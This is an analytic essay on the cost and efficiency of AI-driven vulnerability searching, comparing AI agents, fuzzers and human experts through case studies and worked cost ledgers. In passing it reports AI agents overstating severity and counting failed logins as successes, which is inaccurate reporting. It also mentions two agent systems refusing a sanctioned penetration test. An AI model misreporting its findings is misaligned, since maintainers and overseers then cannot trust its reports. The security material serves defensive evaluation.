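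Some problems have no best method to come close to. Manuel Blum's speedup theorem of 1967 shows that for certain problems, every program has a much faster alternative, which in turn has a much faster one, without end. But Blum constructed these problems to have this property, and no procedure can generate the whole series of faster programs. The theorem also concerns problems with infinitely many possible inputs, so it does not imply that somebody can always search FreeBSD using fewer tokens. Because tokens are counted in whole numbers, some strategy for a single finite task uses the fewest, even if nobody can identify it.

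### Why the no-free-lunch theorems settle little

In the 1990s David Wolpert and William Macready proved that all search methods that never look in the same place twice perform equally well when averaged over all possible problems of a given size. This "no free lunch" theorem seems to rule out any claim that one way of searching for vulnerabilities is better than another.

A program with four files, each either flawed or sound, has 16 possible patterns of flaws. A searcher who starts with the internet-facing file finds a flaw there in eight patterns, and one who starts with the file of help messages also succeeds in eight. The two choices tie because a plain average over the 16 patterns gives a flaw in the help messages as much weight as a flaw in the internet-facing file.

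Igel and Toussaint, in *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, explain that when all the problems in a set are equally likely, every method ties if and only if the set also contains every rearrangement of each problem. For real software to meet this condition, any arrangement of flaws among the files would have to be as likely as a random reshuffling of it. Igel and Toussaint think practical problems are unlikely to meet the condition, and McDermott (2019), in *When and Why Metaheuristics Researchers Can Ignore "No Free Lunch" Theorems*, agrees.

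The theorems also cover only "black-box" methods, which learn nothing except the results from places they have already tried. An agent that reads source code learns much more.

Wolpert (2020), in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, says the theorems were never meant to recommend treating all problems as equally likely, but also warns that the unequal likelihood of real problems doesn't by itself show which method to use. Choosing between an expert's guess and a model's guess still requires evidence about where flaws in real programs lie.

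### What a fair claim of a cheaper method requires

Finding one cheaper method proves that the established method isn't the most efficient, but a single successful run doesn't prove that a method is cheaper, because it may have been luck. Suppose an established method costs $1,000 per success, and a new method that costs $50 per run finds a flaw on its first run. If only one in 20 of the new method's runs succeeds, it also costs $1,000 per success on average, and it had a 5% chance of succeeding on its first run. Three successes in three runs would be much stronger evidence, putting the success rate above about 37% and the cost per success below about $136, with 95% confidence.

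A fair claim that something cheaper exists should meet five conditions:

- The claimant fixes the method, the budget and the measure of success beforehand.
- Both methods search the same targets.
- Nobody uses knowledge of the answer, and the model has not met the flaw in its training data.
- The cost includes every failed run.
- The claimant repeats the test often enough to rule out luck.

Picking the best method after seeing the results can make a poor method look good. If 32 methods each have a 10% chance of finding a flaw, at least one will find it about 97% of the time, and a report on that one alone would make it look like a breakthrough. *How Much Does the Harness Matter, and for Whom?* (2026) faced this risk when it tested four models under eight conditions. It set one main comparison in advance and averaged two runs of everything. Repetition mattered because, in one part of the study,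 only between 35% and 83% of the flaws a model found in either run were found in both.

None of the tests in the dispute between AISLE and Anthropic met all five conditions. The claim of a cheaper method is therefore unproven, though it may well be true.

### A cheaper model or a cheaper strategy

Xint's *The falling cost of a hack* reports a steep fall in the cost of finding one critical flaw in Chrome's V8 engine. Xint sells AI searches for vulnerabilities, so it benefits if customers believe attacks are getting cheaper. It tried seven publicly available models on the flaw, which it says was not in their training data. The best early model ran for 25 hours, at a cost of $350, without finding it. In July 2026 a model found it for $43, and in September one found it in 13 minutes for $4.24. Xint dates the failure to May in one place and to "eight months ago" in another, so it is unclear how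 quickly the cost fell before July.

The price fell about tenfold in two months, from $43 to $4.24. It would be wrong to measure the fall from $350, because the search that cost $350 found nothing. However, the tenfold fall concerns a single flaw, and it also matters whether these prices include failed runs.

The same strategy costs less with a model that has cheaper tokens, needs fewer of them, or succeeds more often. Using a better strategy with the same model can also lower the cost. To measure the effect of strategy, a tester has to keep the model fixed and change the strategy. Xint compared models, so its figures are evidence of cheaper models but provide little evidence about strategy.

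It is fair to compare a search only with the methods available at the time. Nobody could have bought the September model in the spring, so the figures don't show that spending $350 then was wasteful. Waiting is one of the available methods, and a defender in July who could foresee the drop in cost might have saved $39 by waiting until September, at the risk that an attacker would find the flaw first.

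Xint also pointed the models at a flaw it knew existed, so its prices, like Vidoc's $30 per file, exclude the cost of searching code without a flaw.

### When nobody has shown a cheaper way

The failure to find a more efficient alternative to a resource-intensive search is stronger evidence that the search is efficient when people have looked harder for one. Suppose there is initially a 50% chance that a much more efficient method exists. If researchers have looked hard enough to find such a method 90% of the time when it exists, their failure lowers that chance to 9%, but if they would have found it only 10% of the time, the chance is still 47%.

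People have not looked very hard for cheaper ways to find vulnerabilities with AI. Nobody has published a fair comparison of broad and narrow search, and each new model makes earlier comparisons less relevant. AISLE and its competitors have a strong commercial reason to look for cheaper methods, so if they repeatedly failed, that would be some evidence that none exist. But companies seldom publish failures, and an attacker with a cheaper method has good reason to keep it secret.

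A more efficient method also saves no effort until the searcher knows that it works. According to Dwarkesh Podcast's *Inside the OpenAI agent swarm that hacked Hugging Face*, the agents in that 2026 incident kept searching for days although they already had an efficient method that would have worked.

### Judging a search from its own record

The results of a search can show whether it is likely to keep finding things, even when there is no other method to compare it with. The usual tool is the Good–Turing estimate. The Fuzzing Book's *When To Stop Fuzzing* recounts that Alan Turing and I. J. Good invented it while working on the German navy's Enigma cipher. If *n* tries have produced *f*₁ findings that turned up exactly once, the chance that the next try produces something new is about *f*₁/*n*. This is because any of the tries could have come last, and *f*₁ of them found something that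 none of the others did.

Böhme (2018) applied this to fuzzing in *STADS* by treating it like a wildlife survey, in which each input is an animal and its path through the program is its species. In one example, Böhme ran the fuzzer AFL for a week on libjpeg-turbo, a library that reads images.

| | After 12 hours | After 24 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs tried | 63.6 million | 124.8 million |
| Paths seen exactly once | 447 | 95 |
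| Estimated chance that the next input takes a new path | 7 in a million | 0.8 in a million |
| Expected wait for a new path | 1.6 minutes | 15 minutes |
| Time since the last new path | 18 minutes | 31 seconds |

Someone who looked only at the time since the last discovery would have stopped after 12 hours and continued after 24, the opposite of what the estimates suggest.

Böhme also estimated how many paths the fuzzer could ever reach, using the formula *S* + *f*₁²/(2*f*₂), where *S* is the number of paths found so far and *f*₂ is the number seen exactly twice. The estimate was about 6,370 paths after 12 hours, about 5,200 after 24, and 5,408 at the end of the week, when the fuzzer had found 5,392. Such estimates can therefore be too high or too low. The 12-hour estimate was about 18% above the final one, and the 24-hour estimate was below the number the fuzzer went on to find.

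AFL found no crashes during that week. An undiscovered crash would lie on an undiscovered path, so the chance that the next input reveals a vulnerability is at most the chance that it reveals a new path. *Dependency aware Residual Risk Analysis* (2026) defines residual risk as the chance that the next input reveals a bug. Most new paths are harmless, so the residual risk may be far below the chance of finding a new path.

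A run by an AI agent can produce several findings, so *f*₁/*n* estimates how many new ones the next run will add. Suppose 1,000 runs at $20 each find 40 flaws, 12 of them exactly once. The average cost is $500 per flaw, but the next run should add only 0.012 new flaws, so the next flaw should cost about $1,670. The record can therefore show that a search was worth its price so far and that continuing it would not be, but not whether a different method would have cost less.

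The estimate also covers only what that searcher can find. *The History Is the Detector* (2026) describes a scanner in which fixed rules select suspicious code and an AI model judges it. Ten identical scans of the image library Pillow each reported between 125 and 147 locations. Together they reported 243 different locations, only 56 of which appeared in all ten scans. The second scan added 32 new locations on average, and the third added 18. The paper estimates that the scanner could report 302 locations in total, so ten scans had found about 80% of them. But developers later fixed 21 vulnerabilities that were present in that version of Pillow, and the rules had passed only five of them to the model, so repeating the scan could not have found the other 16.

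False reports distort the count as well. In *Snyk VulnBench JS 1.0* (2026), from the security company Snyk, AI models scanned the same JavaScript code five times. Of the 158 findings that matched those of Snyk's own scanner, 134 appeared in all five scans. Of the 161 unmatched reports, 80 appeared only once. The Good–Turing formula predicts about 16 new unmatched reports from one more round of scans. Some might be real flaws that Snyk's scanner missed, but if most are false, the search would seem to have many flaws left to find when it was mainly producing new mistakes.

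This problem gets worse as a search goes on. *NOVA* (Avestimehr, Duffy and Médard, 2026) shows that accepted false reports can come to outnumber real discoveries even if the verifier gets no worse. If a verifier wrongly accepts 1% of false reports, a batch of 100 new flaws and 900 false reports yields about nine false findings. A later batch with two new flaws and 998 false reports yields about ten, five times the number of real ones. The paper also warns that a Good–Turing estimate from the latest batch measures only the variety within that batch, which can be full of different flaws that earlier batches had already found.

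*An Analysis of How Many Undiscovered Vulnerabilities Remain in Information Systems* (2023) rejects this kind of estimate for fuzzing, arguing that people often can't tell whether two crashes come from the same vulnerability and that a fuzzer's results are not independent. Böhme's experiments partly answer the objection about independence. On six programs, over a total of 8.2 months of fuzzing, the estimates became more accurate as the number of inputs grew, even though AFL learns from earlier inputs. However, those experiments counted paths, which software can tell apart automatically, whereas it often takes a person to decide whether two reports describe the same vulnerability.

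Efficiency is also harder to judge when the searcher learns. Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz (2021) point out in *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing* that a fuzzer's chance of finding a particular error rises as it learns, so its past tries are not a fair sample of its next ones. They developed estimates that correct for this in fuzzers. Agents that build tools and share discoveries, as Anthropic's 45 did, also change their chances of finding something.

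The meaning of the estimate depends on who is searching. *An Upper Bound on the Probability That a User Encounters an Undiscovered Defect* (Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas, 2026) applies the same formula to reports from people testing software before its release. If the testers resemble later users, *f*₁/*n* is, on average, a cautious estimate of the chance that a user will meet an unknown defect. In the paper's simulation with 20 equally common defects and 50 reports, the average estimate was 8.1% and the true figure 7.7%, but the estimate was at least as high as the true value in only 57% of samples. When a company's own agents search, the estimate describes what those agents would find next. An attacker using a different model has different chances, and may easily find a flaw that the company's agents would almost never find.

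## What belongs in the cost of a search

Most published prices for AI searches cover only the fees for running the model, and leave out the cost of checking reports, setting up the search, and making repairs. In a hypothetical search, 1,000 runs cost $20 each, and 40 of them end in a report. Reviewing each report takes $500 worth of an expert's time, and 30 of the reports turn out to describe real flaws. Including the review doubles the cost per real flaw, from about $667 to about $1,333.

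| Item (illustrative figures) | Amount | Total so far | Total per real flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fees for the 40 runs that produced a report | $800 | $800 | $27 |
| Fees for the 960 runs that produced none | $19,200 | $20,000 | $667 |
| Expert review of 40 reports | $20,000 | $40,000 | $1,333 |
| Setting up the search | $9,000 | $49,000 | $1,633 |
| Repairing 30 flaws at $1,000 each | $30,000 | $79,000 | $2,633 |

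The fees are similar to those for Anthropic's OpenBSD search, but the other amounts are guesses. Counting only fees, each real flaw costs $667. Including review doubles the total to $40,000, or $1,333 per real flaw. Each repaired flaw costs about four times the fees-only figure.

Which costs to include depends on the decision. A flaw costs the same to repair whichever model found it, so someone choosing between two models can leave out repairs. But someone deciding whether to search at all has to include them, because finding a flaw protects nobody until somebody repairs it.

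The share of reports that are real makes a large difference. In the next table, the fees stay at $20,000 and the number of reports stays at 40.

| Share of reports that are real | Real flaws | Cost per real flaw, fees only | Cost per real flaw, with review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 36 | $556 | $1,111 |
| 75% | 30 | $667 | $1,333 |
| 50% | 20 | $1,000 | $2,000 |
| 25% | 10 | $2,000 | $4,000 |
| 5% | 2 | $10,000 | $20,000 |

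The share can also fall because a search produces more false reports while finding the same number of real flaws. If the 30 real flaws arrive among 120 reports, fees alone still come to $667 per real flaw, but review now costs $60,000, which brings the full cost to $2,667 per real flaw. A good verifier lowers the cost of review. If a memory detector has already confirmed the flaws and review costs only $50 per report, the original search costs $733 per real flaw.

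### The cost of the next finding

The $1,333 is an average, but someone deciding whether to continue needs to know the cost of finding the next flaw. Suppose a second round of 1,000 runs on the same program also costs $20,000 and returns 40 reports. Of these, 22 repeat flaws from the first round, 10 are false, and 8 are real and new. Review costs $50 for each repeat and $500 for each of the others, or $10,100 in total. The second round therefore costs $30,100 for eight new flaws, or about $3,760 each.

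The average over both rounds is still only $1,845 per flaw. A company that values a flaw at $2,500 might pay for a third round because of that average, even though the second round cost more than it was worth.

Set-up costs raise the average cost per finding but not the cost of the next one. Once the company has spent the $9,000, stopping won't recover it, so that money should count only in deciding whether to build the search.

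### What $152 paid for in the AI Cyber Challenge

DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency, ran a competition from 2023 to 2025 for systems that find and repair software flaws without human help. In the final, seven teams' systems worked for about 143 hours on real open-source programs in which the organisers had planted 63 flaws. The systems found 54 of the planted flaws and repaired 43, according to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025). They also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted, and supplied 11 repairs for such flaws.

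DARPA puts the average cost at about $152 per competition task and notes that bug bounties range from hundreds to hundreds of thousands of dollars. Carney's slides in *Announcing the Winners of DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge* define the $152 as the cost of one success, which could be a proof that a flaw exists, a repair, a correct judgement of somebody else's warning, or a bundle linking these. One team could score several successes on the same flaw, and other teams could score on it too, so the $152 is not the cost per flaw.

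The seven teams spent $359,000 in total, or about $5,000 for each of the 72 distinct flaws, which is 33 times the advertised figure. This estimate is probably too high for a single buyer, who would need only one of the seven systems. The average team spent about $51,000, though one system alone might not have found all 72 flaws.

Model fees made up $82,000 of the $359,000 spent on these searches, less than a quarter. The rest paid for rented computers to compile programs and run fuzzers.

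Both figures also leave out the cost of developing the systems. DARPA says Anthropic, Google and OpenAI each donated $350,000 in model credits to help the teams prepare, a total of almost 13 times what the teams spent on models in the final. The top three teams won a combined $8.5 million. Assigning all of this to 72 flaws would be unfair, because DARPA wanted reusable systems and required the teams to release theirs as open-source software. If others use them for thousands of searches, the set-up cost per flaw could become small.

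The competition also penalized false reports. *SoK* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026) explains that a team lost almost nothing if 90% of its submissions on a program were correct, 6% of its points there if half were, and 13% if 40% were. This is lenient compared with the invented ledger, where a fall from 90% to 50% raises the cost of a real flaw by 80%. Even so, the penalties dropped Theori behind Trail of Bits, into third place. In Carney's slides, Theori also won an award for spending the least money per repaired flaw, although only 44% of its submissions were correct. It might not have been the cheapest if the award had counted the cost of checking submissions by hand.

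Duplicates carried no accuracy penalty, so teams had reason to submit quickly. After one team's system crashed, its only output was more than 1,200 proofs of a single flaw, according to Zhang and colleagues. Automatic checks could process them in the competition, but a small group of volunteers receiving them would have had to notice that they all showed the same flaw.

### Cost against simulated money

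Smart contracts make it easier to compare cost with value, because each one holds a known amount of money. One version of Anthropic's SCONE-bench contains 405 contracts that attackers exploited between 2020 and 2025. Epoch AI scores it by the share of contracts broken, not by the simulated money stolen, and counts a contract as broken if any of eight attempts succeeds.

Each success on that measure may therefore require paying for eight attempts. A sweep of live contracts would also include many that nobody can rob. Suppose someone makes eight attempts at $2 each on 1,000 contracts and finds two that can be robbed, each holding $10,000. The sweep costs $16,000 and the simulated loot is $20,000. If each of the two held $5,000 instead, the loot would be $10,000, which is less than the cost of the sweep.

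Simulated theft is also an imperfect measure for a defender, because the owners would lose the simulated amount only if an attacker found the same flaw before they repaired it.

### Discounts and the cost of the model

A model's price may not cover what it costs to run. Anthropic's free credits for Mythos Preview reduce what a searcher pays, but not the computing the search uses. If the provider in the ledger charged half of its own running costs, the 1,000 runs would actually cost $40,000, and each real flaw would cost $2,000 after review. The searcher can still use the price it pays, as long as it expects the discount to last. Judging whether AI search is an efficient use of society's resources requires the full cost.

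The cost of developing the model is harder to assign. Carlini and colleagues say that Anthropic did not explicitly train Mythos Preview to find and exploit vulnerabilities, and that these abilities came from general improvements in coding, reasoning and autonomy. The same training made the model better at work unrelated to security, so any division of the cost is partly arbitrary. Suppose a hypothetical model cost $1 billion to develop and found 6,000 real flaws. Charging 1% of the development cost to security adds about $1,700 per flaw, while charging 10% adds about $17,000.

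A government deciding whether to fund a new model for finding vulnerabilities should include the cost of developing it in the cost of the search. A company renting an existing model can ignore the development cost, because its search doesn't change what the developer has already spent.

### Anthropic's paid reviewers

Anthropic pays six outside security firms to check findings, and these firms also write the reports for the software's maintainers. Anthropic (2026) publishes the running totals, which include findings by Mythos Preview and other Claude models. The totals as of 2 November 2026 were as follows.

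| Stage | Findings |
|---|---|
| Suspected by a model | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by the outside firms | 6,376 |
| Judged real by the firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Repaired | 629 |

The firms judged 94.2% of what they reviewed to be real, but they had reviewed only about a sixth of the suspected flaws. At the ledger's invented $500 each, the completed reviews would have cost about $3.2 million, and reviewing the rest would cost another $15.8 million. Anthropic has also sent maintainers 3,225 of the 5,087 reports without this independent review, sometimes because the maintainers asked for unreviewed findings. The maintainers then have to sort out any false reports themselves.

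Maintainers had repaired 12% of the reported flaws. They had not necessarily rejected the rest, since repairs take time and many of the reports were recent. But repairs were falling behind. Around the beginning of September, *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) counted roughly 2,500 findings that had reached maintainers and 421 repairs on Anthropic's dashboard. Two months later, the number of reports had doubled, but repairs had risen by only about half. The figures are a little uncertain, because Anthropic's detailed ledger showed 202 repairs rather than 421.

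The share of findings that are useful to maintainers is also lower than 94.2%. Anthropic counts a flaw as real even if someone had already reported it or maintainers are unlikely to repair it, for example because ordinary use seldom reaches the code. Garrity found 18 flaws that maintainers had repaired before Anthropic reported them, and 245 findings that Anthropic had withdrawn. If six of the 30 real flaws in the ledger were already known, each new flaw would cost $1,667 instead of $1,333.

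Agreement with the model's severity ratings has depended on who was judging. Anthropic's contractors gave exactly the same rating as the model in 89% of the company's first 198 reviews. Among the later findings that Garrity could compare, Claude had rated 91.5% high or critical, but the maintainers rated only 51.3% that way. Maintainers know best how people use their software, though they may have reasons to play down a flaw. For a buyer who wants only serious flaws, accepting the maintainers' ratings would nearly double the cost per flaw.

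### Costs passed on to curl

A searcher can make its own costs look lower by leaving review to maintainers. In the ledger, a searcher that sends them all 40 reports unreviewed pays $20,000 and can advertise a cost of $667 per real flaw. The maintainers' review costs another $20,000, so the search still costs $40,000.

The curl project used to pay for vulnerability reports, from $500 for a minor flaw to $10,000 for a critical one. In earlier years, about one report in six described a real vulnerability. As people began submitting AI-written reports, many of them nonsense, the share fell to one in 20 or 30, by Stenberg's estimate. The project ended its bounty on 1 February 2026.

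Nonsense reports then largely stopped, but reports overall came in about twice as fast as in 2025. Stenberg (2026) wrote in *High-Quality Chaos* that the share of reports confirmed as vulnerabilities was back to 15 to 16% by April. Ending the bounty may have helped, but people from more than two dozen other projects told Stenberg they saw the same trend, so better models probably explain much of the change.

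The reports improved, but maintainers still had more work. Suppose again that reviewing a report takes $500 worth of time. In the bad period, 100 reports might contain four real vulnerabilities, so each would take $12,500 of review. At the new rate, 200 reports would contain 31, at about $3,200 each. The cost of confirming a vulnerability falls by about three-quarters, while the total cost of review doubles from $50,000 to $100,000. These amounts are illustrative and leave out the additional repairs.

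By May curl was receiving more than one report a day. Stenberg (2026) explains in *The pressure* that for each report, someone has to check the claim, judge its importance, write a fix, work out when the mistake entered the code, and write a public notice. This took up almost all of Stenberg's working days and displaced other work on curl. One engineer from the security company Trail of Bits spent a dedicated week on the code, presumably using OpenAI's models, and produced 22 issues. According to Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] June 12, 2026*, the project was treating one of them as a confirmed vulnerability at the time. Somebody else paid for the engineer's time, but the maintainers had to deal with all 22 issues.

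Maintainers can't ignore minor reports either, because if they refuse to register a real vulnerability in the public catalogue, the reporter can appeal and another organisation will register it. The curl project accepted no vulnerability reports in July so that its maintainers could recover. Stenberg (2026), in *All posts by Daniel Stenberg*, reports that paying customers kept their support during the pause, but no new company bought a support contract. Most companies that use curl therefore still get its security work without paying for it.

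Since 26 October, curl's maintainers have handled minor and moderate vulnerabilities in public, hoping that more people will help. Stenberg concedes that this gives attackers slightly longer to exploit a flaw before users receive the fix. Some of the cost has therefore moved again, this time from the maintainers to users.

### Repairs written by AI

If models could also write reliable repairs, much of this burden would disappear. 1Password's *How information quality impacts LLMs' ability to patch complex, novel vulnerabilities* (2026) tested this on six recent vulnerabilities, including one in the Linux kernel and one in Chrome. ChatGPT 5.5 and Opus 4.8 wrote 6,480 repairs under varying instructions, some of which contained wrong information. 1Password excluded 400 attempts in which a model seemed to have looked up the official repair. It graded the rest as follows; the smaller categories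 come from TechRadar's *Shock horror — AI-generated security patches fall short*.

| Result of the repair | Share |
|---|---|
| Fixed the flaw and changed nothing else of importance | 26.0% |
| Fixed the flaw but wrongly changed how the program behaves | 20.1% |
| Fixed the flaw but added a new vulnerability | 2.3% |
| Left the flaw in place | 49.4% |
| Left the flaw in place and added a new vulnerability | 2.2% |

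The share of clean repairs rose only to 31% with carefully checked information about the flaw and how to fix it, and fell to 15% with wrong information. More than a third of the repairs in the first two rows were fragile, because they blocked the known route to a flaw without removing the flaw.

An attempted repair cost $2.11 on average with ChatGPT 5.5 and $2.81 with Opus 4.8. At a 26% success rate, a clean repair costs roughly $8 to $11 in fees, but nobody knows in advance which of the four or so attempts is clean. 1Password's prices exclude the work of confirming that a repair closes the flaw and preserves the program's behaviour. If checking each attempt takes even $100 of an expert's time, a clean repair costs about $395, nearly all of it for checking.

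These results probably understate what models can do with ordinary flaws, because Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet (*Frontier Models' Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*) deliberately chose vulnerabilities whose official fixes involved several files, functions or code paths. The same two models did much of the grading, and people reviewed their disagreements. After publication, critics told 1Password that the test's restrictions may have limited the models.

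In the AI Cyber Challenge, most teams' repairs were correct more than 75% of the time, though two teams' rates were only 32% and 23%. Most of the flaws were planted, and the systems could test their repairs repeatedly before submitting them. A programmer who receives an untested repair for a complicated flaw should expect a result closer to 1Password's.

Curl's experience fits this too. Several of the November reports from Anthropic's scanner included proposed fixes. Some of these were almost exactly right, but more often a person had to work out the fix. One proposed fix would have replaced correct code with a version that introduced the vulnerability described in the report.

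### More discoveries or more spending

More discoveries don't by themselves show that searching has become more efficient. At the 21 organisations Epoch AI followed, the number of recorded high and critical vulnerabilities was 2.4 times its 2025 level in April 2026, when Mythos Preview came out, and 3.6 times in May. But Anthropic's credits, and a similar programme at OpenAI, probably made spending surge at the same time. If an organisation used to find ten flaws for $10,000 and now finds 36 for $36,000, it still pays $1,000 for each.

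Epoch AI infers the surge from the size of these programmes and doesn't measure what each organisation spent. Spending may also not fully explain the increase in discoveries. If each doubling of effort on the same code adds about the same number of flaws, as Böhme and Falk found for fuzzers, finding 3.6 times as many flaws would require far more than 3.6 times the money. An organisation that used the credits on code nobody had searched would not face that limit. Separating the two explanations would require spending and discovery figures for both Mythos Preview and an older model on the same programs.

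Anyone making such a comparison would also have to state whether the fixed budget covers model fees alone or review as well. Suppose an older model costs $10,000 in fees and returns 60 reports, a newer one costs $20,000 and returns 33, and each finds 30 real flaws. By fees alone, the older model is twice as efficient. If reviewing each report costs $500, the total is $40,000 for the older model and $36,500 for the newer one. Epoch AI suspects that Mythos Preview's main advantage is that it raises fewer false alarms. If so, a comparison at equal model fees would miss most of that advantage.

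## Comparing AI search with human effort

People comparing AI and human searches often confuse money, working time and elapsed time. Working time is the total hours that people or agents spend on a search. Elapsed time is how long somebody waits for the result. The table uses invented figures to compare three ways to find the same flaw. The expert charges $100 an hour and works eight hours a day, and each agent costs $5 an hour.

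| Searcher | Money | Working time | Elapsed time |
|---|---|---|---|
| One expert | $2,000 | 20 hours | 52 hours |
| One agent | $500 | 100 hours | 100 hours |
| 100 agents | $500 | 100 hours | 1 hour |

A hundred agents finish 99 hours sooner than one agent, but they do the same amount of work for the same money. In practice they would do somewhat more work, because some would duplicate what others did. The expert does the least work but costs the most.

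The wait matters when somebody else might find the flaw before its owner repairs it. *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon and Bogart, 2017), a study for the research organisation RAND, examined more than 200 exploits that a private group had collected between 2002 and 2016, all for flaws that had no public fix at the time. Ablon and Bogart estimated that outsiders find and disclose about 5.7% of a stock of such flaws within a year. At that rate, saving 99 hours lowers the chance that somebody else finds the flaw first by only about 0.06 percentage points.

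The risk was probably higher even then, since the estimate leaves out outsiders who keep a flaw secret. It is presumably much higher now that many people search the same programs with the same few models. If it were 5% a week, saving 99 hours would lower the total risk by about three percentage points.

A faster search also helps less when the repair is slow. If the repair takes 30 days, using 100 agents instead of one cuts the total time from 820 hours to 721, or by 12%.

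### Which people to compare with

The right human baseline depends on what would have happened without the AI. A researcher who wants to know whether a model is as skilled as an expert should give both the same task. A company deciding how to spend its security budget might compare the model with a paid team, or with a bounty programme in which many outsiders search and only a few get paid.

Without AI search, a lot of code would realistically go unexamined. Using AI to search a neglected printer driver, for example, saves no expert time, because nobody would have hired an expert to do it. The benefit is the value of the flaws it finds, minus the cost of finding and handling them. Carlini and colleagues describe a similar case, in which Anthropic engineers without formal security training asked Mythos Preview for an exploit in the evening and had a working one by morning. An expert might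 also have built it, but these engineers probably couldn't have on their own.

The age of a flaw is a poor measure of how much effort people spent looking for it. Carlini and colleagues point out that every fuzzer and human reviewer had missed the FFmpeg flaw since 2010, when a code change made it a vulnerability. But nobody recorded how many hours reviewers spent on that part of the program, and it may have been very few.

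The comparison also has to count human failures. Someone who publishes a flaw found over a weekend seldom mentions the weekends that produced nothing, so the cost of that one weekend, like the $50 cost of Anthropic's successful run on OpenBSD, leaves out the failed attempts. Comparing it with the cost of a thousand AI runs understates the cost of human effort. Nosco and colleagues avoided this problem by counting every working day of both their teams.

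### Ten professionals and ARTEMIS

The most direct comparison is in *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (Lin, Jones and colleagues, 2025). Ten professionals and several AI agents looked for flaws in a large university's live computer science network of about 8,000 machines. The professionals and agents all had the access of an ordinary student. The researchers paid each professional a flat $2,000 and asked them to work for at least ten hours.

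The researchers also built their own agent system, ARTEMIS, in which a supervising model assigns tasks to other agents and a separate module is meant to filter out false reports. They tested one version that used only GPT-5 and another that combined several models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Each version ran for 16 hours, but only the first ten counted. The score for each flaw combined how hard it was to find and exploit with how severe it was.

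| Rank | Searcher | Reports | Share valid | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | One professional | 13 | 100% | 111.4 |
| 2 | ARTEMIS, several models | 11 | 82% | 95.2 |
| 3–6 | Four professionals | 7 to 13 | 100% | 65.0 to 90.0 |
| 7 | ARTEMIS, GPT-5 only | 11 | 55% | 53.2 |
| 8–10 | Three professionals | 4 to 6 | 83% to 100% | 39.0 to 53.0 |
| 11 | Codex, OpenAI's coding agent | 7 | 57% | 38.6 |
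| 12–13 | Two professionals | 3 and 4 | 75% and 100% | 25.4 and 26.4 |
| 14–15 | CyAgent, on two models | 5 and 7 | 57% and 80% | 19.4 and 23.6 |

Three other agent systems found nothing because two refused the task and one got stuck early on. The ranking doesn't depend much on the unusual scoring. The better version of ARTEMIS would also have come second on severity alone and third on the number of valid reports.

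Two of the professionals' 71 reports were false, compared with two of 11 for the better version of ARTEMIS and five of 11 for the other. In one kind of false report, ARTEMIS treated a redirect to the login page as a successful login.

The version that came second, beating nine of the ten professionals, cost $59 an hour. The cheapest version, which used GPT-5, cost $18.21 an hour and came seventh. Lin and colleagues compare these prices with the average American penetration tester's salary of $125,034 a year, or about $60 an hour, which is nearly the same as the cost of the second-place version.

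The human cost per valid report depends on the rate of pay used. Over ten hours, the better version of ARTEMIS cost about $590 and made nine valid reports, or $66 each. At $60 an hour, the ten professionals' valid reports would have cost an average of $87 each, and those of the two most productive professionals $46 each. At the $2,000 each professional actually received, the average was $290. The $66 for ARTEMIS leaves out the research team member who watched it throughout. Paying that person $60 an hour would double the figure.

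The ten hours also covered different amounts of work. ARTEMIS ran 2.8 agents at once on average, and as many as eight, so its ten hours included roughly 28 hours of agent work. The top-ranked professional had done a good deal of scouting before the ten hours began.

A team would be a much stronger baseline than any of its members. Together, the ten professionals found 49 different flaws, more than five times as many as the better version of ARTEMIS, and most of these flaws appeared in only one or two people's findings. Lin and colleagues did not run ten copies of ARTEMIS, whose findings might have overlapped more than the professionals' did.

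People and agents also missed different things. Eight of the ten professionals found a serious flaw in a system with a graphical interface. ARTEMIS had trouble operating the interface and reported only minor problems there before moving on. Both versions of ARTEMIS broke into an old server that the professionals gave up on because modern browsers would not open its page.

Lin and colleagues then gave the GPT-5 version hints about four flaws that people had found but it had missed. It found each one with at least one level of hint. When the hints were vague, it often reported other, less serious flaws instead. Lin and colleagues conclude that its main weakness was recognising what to look for. This gives some support to the argument for targeting.

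The study used one network and ran each version of ARTEMIS once, so the exact ranks mean little. The university's staff knew about the test and allowed actions they would normally have blocked. Most penetration tests last one to two weeks, which gives people more time to follow up what they find than this study did. The models date from 2025, and newer ones would probably do much better.

### Exploit development before AI agents

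In Ablon and Bogart's study, people took a median of 22 days to go from finding a flaw to having a working exploit, based on the 159 exploits with the necessary dates. They finished 71% of these within 31 days, but 10% took more than 90 days and the slowest took 955.

The records didn't include how long it took to find the flaws, so Ablon and Bogart asked six companies, teams and individuals. The answers ranged from two weeks to three months and averaged about a month. They estimated that a day's work cost about $805, based on a salary of $150,000 plus 40% for the employer's other costs. At that rate, a month of searching and 22 days of development, converted into working days, cost roughly $30,000 per exploit.

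This estimate treats elapsed time as working time. The 22 days are calendar time, and Ablon and Bogart mention that a developer might have put an exploit aside for months. The actual work could therefore be less. But the median is also little affected by the few exploits that took very long, which would raise the average.

The $30,000 figure also excludes failed searches, as Ablon and Bogart acknowledge. Researchers often studied a product for a week to a month without finding anything usable, then passed it to a colleague. If only one month-long search in three succeeds, the cost per exploit rises to about $64,000.

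RAND's $30,000 and the $20,000 that Anthropic spent on OpenBSD cover different things. Anthropic's total includes failed runs and produced several dozen findings, while RAND's is the cost of one working exploit, excluding failures.

### Why prices are a poor measure of effort

People often use bounties and market prices as the human baseline because they are easier to find than records of hours worked. Ablon and Bogart collected figures from around 2016. Bounty platforms paid an average of $300 to $650 per flaw, although single rewards could reach hundreds of thousands of dollars. Governments paid $50,000 to $100,000 for most of the exploits they bought, and as much as $300,000 for some. The FBI reportedly paid about $1 million for a way to unlock an iPhone.

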